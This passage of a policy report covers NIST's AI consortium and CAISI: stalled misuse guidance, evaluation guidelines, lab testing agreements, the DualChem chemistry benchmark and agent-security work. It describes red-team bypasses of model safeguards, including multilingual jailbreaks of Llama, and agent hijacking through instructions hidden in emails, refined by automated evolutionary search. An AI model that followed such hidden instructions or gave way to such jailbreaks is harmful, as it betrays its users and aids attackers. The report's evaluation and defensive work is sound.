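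Not all the evidence points to ITL. In March 2026, NIST still counted the consortium's agreements among CAISI's partnerships. In July, NIST asked how the consortium relates to the agency's other AI research, but answered by repeating the consortium's statement of purpose. It does not appear to have announced a transfer or named the people who lead the task groups. ITL probably directs much of the planned work, but formal responsibility for the consortium remains unclear.

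If so, members can expect to work mostly on standards, templates and evaluation methods, while CAISI tests frontier models under separate agreements with their developers. Members would have less contact with the government's most sensitive testing, but the arrangement could also protect the consortium from CAISI's frequent changes of director. ITL has also kept some of the older vocabulary. On the same September page, NIST still says the laboratory's workshops aim for a shared understanding of "trustworthy AI", a term it removed from the consortium's purpose in May.

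### Output since August 2026

No task group appears to have announced a meeting, draft or result since August, when NIST expected work to resume. ITL's list of recent events includes a 17 September webinar on using an AI agent to add information to a database of software flaws, but no consortium meeting. The groups could have met privately.

NIST did publish on closely related subjects. It accepted comments on the documentation draft until 16 September. The draft's foreword describes it as part of the zero drafts project and does not mention the consortium. In early August NIST also released the "TEVV-Athlon", a draft framework for evaluating AI systems, with comments open until 6 October. The framework is a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests around their own needs (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

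ANSI reported the release on 10 August, so NIST must have done nearly all of the work before the task groups could have restarted. Members may have commented on either draft, as anyone could, but neither draft is good evidence that the new groups are active.

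## What happened to the unfinished documents

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, NIST had finished its guide to the risks of generative AI and its report on synthetic content. Its guidance on the misuse of powerful models was still a draft, and NIST does not appear to have finished it since. NIST also never released a report on a red-teaming exercise from the last months of the Biden administration.

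NIST seldom said which documents the consortium's members had helped write, so several links in this table are based only on the fact that a working group covered the same subject.

| Document | Position in late 2026 | Link to the consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | Finished in July 2024 | Partial: a working group covered the subject, but NIST credited a different group |
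| Synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | Finished in November 2024 | Probable: a working group covered the subject |
| Template for reporting generative AI risk management | No known publication | Firm: members presented it in December 2024 |
| Guidance on misuse of powerful models (AI 800-1) | Second draft, January 2025 | Probable: members worked on closely related subjects |
| Red-teaming report | Withheld by NIST | Indirect: a member helped to run the exercise |
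| Practices for automated evaluations (AI 800-2) | Draft, January 2026; no known final version | None stated |
| Statistical models for evaluations (AI 800-3) | Finished by March 2026 | None stated |
| Monitoring after deployment (AI 800-4) | Finished by March 2026 | None stated |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Under revision | Older than the consortium |

NIST has not announced that any of these documents replaces another. The closest to a replacement is a November 2026 draft, which may reuse the misuse guidance's document number.

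### The two reports finished under Biden

NIST released the generative AI profile, which applies the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, on 26 July 2024, the deadline in Biden's executive order. It suggests about 200 actions for managing 12 risks, including confident falsehoods, leaks of personal data, harmful bias and help with chemical or biological weapons. A company with a customer service chatbot could use it to decide what to test before launch and how to handle complaints afterwards.

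The consortium probably played only a modest part in writing the profile. NIST credited a public working group on generative AI that it had set up in 2023, which had more than 2,500 participants. The consortium's own group on the subject started only months before the profile came out. That group's members went on to develop the reporting template, which has the clearest link to the consortium of any document in the table, though the least record of it remains.

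The profile was still available in mid-2026 on NIST's web page for the AI Risk Management Framework. Under a 2025 Texas law, a company that discovers its own violation can defend itself partly by showing that it substantially followed the profile.

NIST finished the report on synthetic content, AI 100-4, in November 2024. It surveys ways to document where a picture or recording came from, mark it as AI-made, detect AI-made content that has no mark, and stop AI systems from producing sexual images of children or of real people who haven't consented. NIST concluded that no single technique would be enough. For example, a watermark helps only if the maker of the image generator adds one and nobody removes it.

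Four months later, NIST removed work on digital content from the members' agreement. The change ended the invitation to do more of that work but did not withdraw the report, and there is no sign that NIST has withdrawn it since.

### The misuse guidance left in draft

The institute wrote AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. On NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a page of the old institute's website, the agency described its subject as the risk that people will deliberately misuse such models to cause harm. The first draft came out in July 2024 to meet a task in Biden's order, and MeriTalk counted 27 pages and seven main approaches. Under that draft, a developer would:

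1. anticipate how people might misuse a planned model;
2. make a plan for managing the risk;
3. protect the model against theft;
4. measure the risk of misuse;
5. make sure that the risk is under control before releasing the model;
6. watch for misuse after release and respond to it;
7. tell the public enough about the risk and how the company manages it.

These steps would sometimes cost a developer money. If a model was found to give real help to someone making a nerve agent, the company would have to add safeguards, limit access or postpone the release. The guidance was voluntary, so the institute could not have required any of this, but customers, insurers and legislators could have used a finished version to decide what to expect of a careful developer.

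The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. It added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, according to the official notice reproduced by FR Tracker. It also put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. For example, a model that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin adds little danger.

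The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the changes, including fuller guidance for the other companies in an AI product's supply chain. Those companies matter because a model's developer often does not run the service people use. A firm that hosts someone else's model may be the only one able to see that a customer is trying to plan an attack.

The consortium was probably linked to the draft, but no documents confirm this. In December 2024, members presented research on misuse and safeguards, which was close to the draft's subject. But NIST attributed its changes to the draft to public comments, which members could have submitted like anyone else.

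Trump revoked the order behind the AI 800-1 guidance while NIST was accepting comments on the second draft. Comments were due by 15 March 2025, and NIST does not appear to have published a third draft or a final version after that date. NIST's (2026) list of current drafts, updated on 2 March 2026, still included AI 800-1. This is weak evidence that anyone was working on it, because the list also included the superseded first draft and a 2021 proposal on AI bias that NIST had finished in 2022.

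Later that month, NIST presented its guidelines for AI evaluations to its outside advisers, naming AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 but not AI 800-1. Its list of upcoming guidelines included one on agent security and one to help developers prevent "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on a better model's answers. The institute was therefore still willing to advise developers on managing a risk, though in this case the risk was to their own technology.

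NIST has not explained why it stopped. The revocation of Biden's order is an obvious reason but probably not a sufficient one, since in March 2025 NIST finished its guidelines on differential privacy, which also came from that order. A staff shortage may have contributed, although the institute later wrote three other documents in the same series. The main problem may have been the subject. Guidance that could lead a company to delay a product fitted badly with a policy of removing barriers to AI, while guidance on a mathematical method for protecting personal data did not.

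### The red-teaming report that NIST withheld

In *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025), Will Knight of Wired described a report that NIST completed near the end of Biden's term but did not publish. The report covered a two-day exercise in October 2024, at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in which a few dozen AI researchers tried to make AI systems misbehave.

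NIST held the exercise through its ARIA programme, together with Humane Intelligence, an organisation that specialises in testing AI. The participants attacked four products:

- Llama, Meta's openly available language model;
- Anote, a platform for building and adjusting AI models;
- a system from Robust Intelligence, a company that Cisco had bought, for blocking attacks on AI;
- Synthesia's platform for generating AI avatars.

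Staff from the companies also took part. Participants used the generative AI profile, AI 600-1, to decide what counted as a failure, so the exercise tested the government's guidance as well as the products.

Participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' protections. The systems produced misinformation, leaked personal data and helped with cyberattacks. Participants also got Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by writing to it in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi and Telugu. A company that tests its safeguards mainly in English could easily miss this last problem.

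The 139 failures show that skilled people could break these systems in many ways, but the figure cannot be used to rank the systems or calculate a failure rate. It combines four very different products and does not reflect how serious each failure was or how many attempts it took. With a larger team or a third day, the testers would probably have found more.

The results for the profile may have been more valuable. Participants found some of its risk categories useful and others too poorly defined to apply. For example, the profile includes the risk that users become emotionally attached to an AI system, which would be much harder to demonstrate in a two-day exercise than a leaked phone number. Alice Qian Zhang, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon who took part, told Wired that publication would have helped others learn where the framework does and does not work for red-teaming. NIST had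 issued the profile only three months before the exercise, so the results were early evidence of which parts needed fixing.

Knight's sources said the report was one of several AI documents that NIST withheld for fear of a clash with the incoming administration. They did not describe an order from Trump's team. If the sources are right, officials still working under Biden held the report back because of what they expected Trump to want.

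The sources also thought the trouble had started earlier. One person who was at NIST at the time said it had become very difficult to get any paper out even under Biden, and compared the atmosphere to that around research on climate change or cigarettes. Some people suspected officials had already begun to avoid subjects related to diversity. Others thought the government had become more interested in weapons risks, or wanted a closer relationship with large technology companies. These explanations could all be partly true, but most of the people who gave them spoke anonymously, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department answered Wired's questions.

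The report's link to the consortium is indirect. Humane Intelligence, Meta and Carnegie Mellon were all members, and the consortium had a working group on red-teaming. But the consortium had more than 280 members, so almost any large AI exercise in the United States would have involved some of them. Knight connects the event to ARIA, and there is no good evidence that the working group planned it or wrote the report.

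Two weeks before Knight's article appeared, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a very similar activity, "hackathons" in which academic researchers would test AI systems for security flaws and other weaknesses. NIST had a finished report on how to run such an event and on what went wrong with the government's own guidance, but it had not officially published the report for organisers of the next event to read.

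### Practices for automated evaluations

CAISI released its first major evaluation guideline, AI 800-2, in draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is for technical staff who evaluate language models and AI agents, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an independent tester. An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can give to a model and score.

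The draft covers the three stages of such a test: deciding what to measure and choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Each stage affects the final number. A bank might choose a general mathematics test when it wants to know whether a model can read loan documents. Even with a suitable test, one evaluator might let the model use a calculator and another might not. If their reports leave this out, a reader could mistake a difference in test conditions for a difference between models.

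The institute drew on its own experience of testing frontier models with leading US companies, and on research at NIST and elsewhere. It did not mention the consortium in its announcement. It accepted comments only by email, until 31 March 2026, and did not plan to publish them. People could also submit comments on AI 800-1 through regulations.gov, the government's public comment website, so outsiders had a better chance of seeing what companies and advocacy groups had asked for.

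At least one respondent published its own comments. Researchers at Princeton University noted that the draft focuses on models' capabilities, though many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. They urged NIST to treat reliability as an equally basic goal. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly might always fail on the same difficult ones, or it might get a different fifth of them wrong each time. A hospital could work around predictable failures by not using the model for those cases, but it could hardly do so if the failures changed each time.

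NIST does not appear to have issued a final version of AI 800-2. The draft can still help evaluators, but they cannot be sure which of its practices NIST will keep.

### Managing a danger and measuring a system

AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, overlaps with AI 800-2 because a developer has to measure a danger to manage it. Measurement was the fourth step in AI 800-1, and an evaluator could use AI 800-2 to run a better test of dangerous knowledge. The documents differ in what happens once the result is known.

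Suppose a new model correctly answers 80% of the questions on a test of laboratory skills that could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Under AI 800-2, the evaluator would check that the test measures those skills, record how they ran it, estimate the uncertainty in the score and report the result clearly. A company could do all of this well and still release the model without any safeguards.

Under AI 800-1, the company would also have to decide what the score meant for the public, which involves judgements about acceptable risk that no benchmark can make. It would consider whether a person with bad intentions could already get the same help elsewhere, who might try to steal the model, and whether the safeguards would hold. It would also need a plan for what to do if the risk was too high, and would have to keep monitoring the model after release.

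AI 800-2 has the advantage of a much wider audience, since many organisations test AI but very few build frontier models, and sound measurements are useful to people who disagree about regulation. Guidance on testing is also closer to NIST's traditional work as a measurement agency than advice on when a company should hold back a product. But developers needed less help with running benchmarks than with deciding what to do about a worrying result. NIST acknowledged that automated tests cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, but the further guidelines it promised at the time were for other kinds of evaluation, and it did not mention managing misuse.

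NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released on 24 November 2026, is open for comment until 22 February 2027. It is about measuring "uplift", the extent to which an AI system improves what people can do, which is closely related to marginal risk. A tester might give the same laboratory problem to two groups of people, let only one group use the model, and compare the results. That gives better evidence of danger than the model's score on a written test, because a person may misunderstand a correct answer or already know how to find it.

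The draft may have replaced AI 800-1, judging by its number, SP 2400-801. Earlier in November, NIST (2026) released a draft edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning as SP 2400-102, and the previous edition was AI 100-2. If NIST converted its other numbers in the same way, AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. However, the uplift draft has a different title and a narrower subject than AI 800-1, and NIST may have started a new series at 801. Even if NIST reused the number on purpose, a document on evaluating uplift would replace only the part of the misuse guidance on measurement.

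### Statistical models and monitoring after release

AI 800-3 addresses the uncertainty in benchmark scores, which evaluators often ignore. If a model answers 160 of 200 questions correctly, its score is 80%, but people usually want to know how it would do on similar questions outside the test. If the 200 questions are a random sample of a much larger set, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 86% for its accuracy on the full set. Another model that scores 83% might therefore not be better.

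NIST proposed a family of methods called generalized linear mixed models to estimate this wider accuracy. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a particular question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *d*:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

When a model's ability, *a*, equals a question's difficulty, *d*, the model has a 50% chance of being right. That chance rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Evaluators estimate the difficulties from many models' answers and treat the questions as a sample from a larger population. They can then calculate how well a model would probably do on new questions, and how uncertain that estimate is.

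NIST tested the approach on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). In many cases, the approach measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. It also estimated the difficulty of individual questions, which can help benchmark makers find flawed ones. For example, if strong models keep missing a question that weak ones answer correctly, the answer key may be wrong.

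The method assumes that benchmark questions are chosen at random, but they rarely are, and no formula can make a set of science questions representative of a doctor's daily work. Still, AI 800-3 is completed measurement science of the kind the consortium was supposed to produce. NIST has not credited the consortium with any part in it.

AI 800-4, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts monitoring into categories and describes the gaps, barriers and open questions in each. It draws on a literature review and three workshops that CAISI held with practitioners in 2025. Monitoring can find problems that testing before release would miss. For example, nurses might check AI-written summaries carefully in the first month of use and hardly at all by the sixth.

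The practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor systems. AI 800-4 records that request but does not provide the guidance, so the work it calls for remains unfinished even though the report is complete. Consortium members may have attended the workshops, but NIST has not linked the workshops to the consortium. The report may be connected to the consortium's future work, because the new task group on evaluation methods is to look for the same three things in its own field.

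Other parts of NIST continued to work on AI dangers. In May 2026 the agency held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report on 2 November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents and may produce resources to help model developers prepare. This work could replace the part of AI 800-1 on responding to misuse after release, but not the advice on whether a model is safe enough to release.

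### The revision of the AI Risk Management Framework

The White House told NIST to remove the references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, but NIST had not done so by mid-2026. NIST stated on its website that the 2023 version "is being revised" but gave no date, and it does not appear to have published a draft.

Some of the changes would be easy. One heading in the framework recommends prioritizing diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce when managing AI risks. NIST could delete those words and still advise companies to consult people with varied experience and expertise, which is much of what the section contains.

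The framework lists fairness, "with harmful bias managed", among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. The White House's instruction, as NIST quotes it, does not specify whether this counts as a reference to DEI. If NIST decides that it does, it would have to remove one of the framework's main ideas. If not, a lender could still use the framework to check whether its software wrongly rejects applicants from one group.

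It is also unclear whether the instruction covers the generative AI profile, which has separate categories for harmful bias, environmental effects and "information integrity", which includes misinformation. Deleting a few references from the framework would leave those categories in place, and companies could get conflicting advice from two NIST documents they are supposed to use together. A thorough revision of the profile could also affect the Texas law, which refers to the profile's most recent version.

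NIST wrote the original framework over several rounds of public drafts, comments and workshops, before the consortium existed. The consortium's members now include many of the companies and researchers who use the framework, so NIST could easily ask them for advice on the revision, but it has not announced that it will. None of the six new task groups has a stated role in the revision, although the ARIA group's toolkit for assessing risks could support the revised framework.

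Meanwhile, NIST has continued to build on the existing framework. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a profile on "trustworthy AI" in critical infrastructure, which would help organisations such as power and water companies choose how to manage AI risks. On 30 September, NIST still listed both the framework and the concept note under their old names on its renamed "Super intelligence" page. An electricity company following NIST's advice that autumn therefore still had to use the January 2023 framework, which NIST intended to change.

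## Testing work done outside the consortium

The government went on testing AI models while the consortium was quiet. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with AI developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some covered advanced models the developers had not yet released.

### Three kinds of agreement

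NIST described CAISI's partnerships to its outside advisers in March 2026. The closest are with frontier laboratories, under memoranda of understanding. CAISI receives the laboratories' models before and after release and shares its results with them in confidence, so that they can improve their safeguards and CAISI can improve its methods. The laboratories also waive their terms of service, which often forbid "jailbreaking" a model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards), something security testers need to try.

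CAISI also has individual CRADAs and data agreements with evaluators and research organisations. These give it private benchmarks, company data that helps it track the spread of AI, and the right to share benchmarks it has improved. Private benchmarks are valuable because a model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the skill being tested.

The consortium's common CRADA is the third kind of agreement. It covers far more organisations than the other two, but it doesn't by itself give the government a model to test.

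| Agreement | Who takes part | What the government gets | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoranda with laboratories | Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI | Models before and after release, and permission to attack them | The agreement's existence; CAISI shares results with the developer in confidence |
| Individual CRADAs and data agreements | METR, RAND, Scale AI, SecureBio, Carnegie Mellon and others | Private benchmarks and proprietary data | Varies; some partners publish their findings |
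| Consortium CRADA | About 190 entries on the October 2026 list | Members' expertise, and any data, models or tools they offer | The member list and the task groups' subjects; members need approval to say more |

In March 2026, CAISI signed an individual CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data that its owner does not want to share. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study ways to evaluate AI when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay secret. For example, a hospital might want to test a company's model on patient records without sharing the records, while the company does not want to share the model. Privacy-preserving machine learning was one of the consortium's nine original tasks, but NIST has not linked the OpenMined project to the consortium.

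### The laboratories that signed

The institute signed its first memoranda, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. MeriTalk identified those earlier agreements as the ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's March slides appear to list three memoranda with frontier laboratories, one more than it had announced, so it may by then have signed with one of the companies named in May.

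The stated purpose of the agreements changed much as the consortium's did. In 2024, NIST wrote of "AI safety research", and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and suggest safety improvements to both companies. By 2026, NIST was emphasising national security, voluntary product improvements and the government's understanding of international competition. Companies still gave the government models before release, and the government tested them.

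Developers often supply versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a good deal of information about them, and someone could later get past the refusal. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, which would be very hard to arrange for a group as large and varied as the consortium.

Other agencies take part in testing through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which CAISI chairs. Its members include the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce pools their specialists and passes findings to national security officials. Its role among government agencies is similar in some ways to the one the consortium was meant to have among outside organisations.

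Meta was slower to sign. On 24 June, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only major US developer holding out against federal review. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, covered the White House's request the same day, and the title's quotation suggests that a deal was close. Meta had been in the consortium since February 2024, but its membership had not settled whether the government could test its models.

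Outsiders also have little access to the rules for this testing. On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Consortium universities that study evaluation methods therefore could not compare their methods with the government's.

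### DualChem

Individual agreements have produced some public research. On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, which builds data and testing systems for AI, published DualChem, a benchmark on chemistry that could be used for good or harm. It was the first benchmark from a partnership the company had announced in February 2025.

The original plan was broader. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* described Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorized to assess models on the institute's behalf. The company promised that developers of any size could use the jointly designed tests and choose whether to share their results with the institute. It listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. The government later chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark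 through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Many safety tests consist of openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions that an honest chemist might ask, about topics such as designing, making and purifying molecules. Chemists wrote the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. Government specialists helped decide the benchmark's scope and how to classify the questions, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

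Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about 50% of the time on average. The best model was right about 67% of the time. Scale also tested people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry, who scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with a model's help.

That gain of 16 percentage points, or uplift, is probably the most useful figure for judging the danger. Sehwag, who led the research, told FedScoop that the team wanted to know how much a novice could gain, but a chemistry graduate is not a novice. Someone with no training has more to learn from a model but is less able to notice its mistakes, so the gain could be larger or smaller for them.

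The models usually answered even when they recognised a question as dual-use. This is not necessarily a fault, since a model that refused every such question would be little help to a student whose experiment had failed. It is more worrying that the researchers expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The models' ratings of how serious a question was also agreed only weakly with the experts'. Telling a model to refuse whatever it considers risky would therefore block some harmless work and let some dangerous requests through.

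Scale kept the test data private, which makes the scores more trustworthy but the questions harder for outsiders to check. Scale also has a commercial interest in the project. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about.

Scale belonged to the consortium, but it made the DualChem benchmark under its separate CRADA, and neither Scale nor FedScoop mentions the consortium when describing the work. The consortium's task group on chemical and biological security has not announced any results. The CRADA did not produce the benchmark quickly either, as DualChem came out 20 months after the partnership began.

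### Agent security and the public request

CAISI did some of its research on AI agents itself. It studied "hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read during a task. For this work, CAISI built a copy of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It described its first experiments in January 2025 and released its improved test code publicly.

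CAISI then built a system that searches for better attacks automatically. The system uses an evolutionary algorithm, which generally makes many variations of an attack, keeps the most successful and varies those again. CAISI can compare models by how much searching it takes to break each one. It told NIST's advisers that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than leading American ones.

NIST also asked the public for advice, in a formal request for information on agent security. It wanted to know:

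- which threats are peculiar to agents, and how those threats may change;
- how developers can make agents more secure, and where ordinary cybersecurity methods fall short;
- how to measure an agent's security and anticipate risks during development;
- how to limit and monitor what an agent can reach once it is in use.

For instance, a company that lets an agent handle its invoices could describe how it stops the agent from paying a fraudulent one. NIST received about 400 submissions.

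The consortium had covered a related question at its January 2025 workshop on agents' tools. A public request reaches people who would never sign a CRADA, but the respondents did not get to test one another's ideas or work on a draft together, as working group members could.

### The AI Technology Evaluation platform

In July 2026, NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a closed testing service for AI models. An organisation can supply an unpublished dataset with a task for models to perform, or it can submit a model. NIST runs the tests, so the model's developer never sees the data. A laboratory that supplies a dataset learns which models do its work best, and a developer learns how its model compares with others.

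NIST's *AITE Overview* describes three initial tests, all of which combine text and images:

| Subject | Number of trials | How NIST scores the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variations in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

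Defense One (2026) described the platform as focused on "AI model safety analysis", which is misleading for these first tests. The tests measure whether a model does a job accurately, not whether it could treat people unfairly or help someone build a weapon. The third test has some bearing on safety in the everyday sense, because a fire service would want to know how often a model misses a fire.

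AITE is more open than the laboratory agreements. Anyone who accepts its rules can ask to join, and NIST promises to publish every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. The service is also very new, and in July the only entry in its table of models was "Example Model 1". According to NIST's *FAQs*, it will accept a "very limited number" of outside tests and models in its first phase. NIST also warns that results on so few tasks may not carry over to other data.

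The founding notice listed testing environments among the consortium's jobs. NIST has now built one with its own participation agreement, so consortium members have to sign up to use it, as non-members do.

### Did individual agreements displace the consortium?

CAISI was testing models and negotiating with laboratories during the months when the consortium published almost nothing, and it had little money or staff to spare. The timing is reasonably consistent with CAISI neglecting the consortium because it preferred to work with companies one at a time, but it doesn't establish that this was the reason.

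Some of the individual work also closely resembles what NIST wanted from the consortium, which more than 200 organisations had joined. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft describes developing "shared frameworks, datasets, and workflows" for assessing risks in advanced AI.

But the institute signed its first individual agreements four months before the consortium's members met in Maryland, and for a while it worked under those agreements and with the consortium at the same time. NIST has not dated the 40 evaluations, so some may come from that period. Another likely cause of the consortium's quiet year is that Trump had revoked the order that gave the working groups most of their tasks, and NIST did not announce new ones until May 2026.

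The consortium could not have done much of the testing. OpenAI would be very unlikely to give an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, to a group that included Google, Anthropic and Meta. A tester that finds a way to get weapons advice from a model also has good reason to tell the developer first. CAISI would have needed confidential agreements for this work no matter how active the consortium was.

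Displacement is more plausible for the work on shared methods, which needs much less secrecy. Consortium members could have helped design DualChem's scoring or discussed the replies on agent security. CAISI's staff may have had no time to organise this, or NIST may have preferred smaller projects it could control more easily. NIST has not published staffing or project records that would settle the question.

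Most members had little to gain from the individual agreements. A civil rights group that knows how lending software fails, for example, has no frontier model for CAISI to test and probably no private benchmark to offer. It can answer a public request, or propose a dataset to AITE if it has one, but the consortium was supposed to include it in regular discussions with the companies that build the models.
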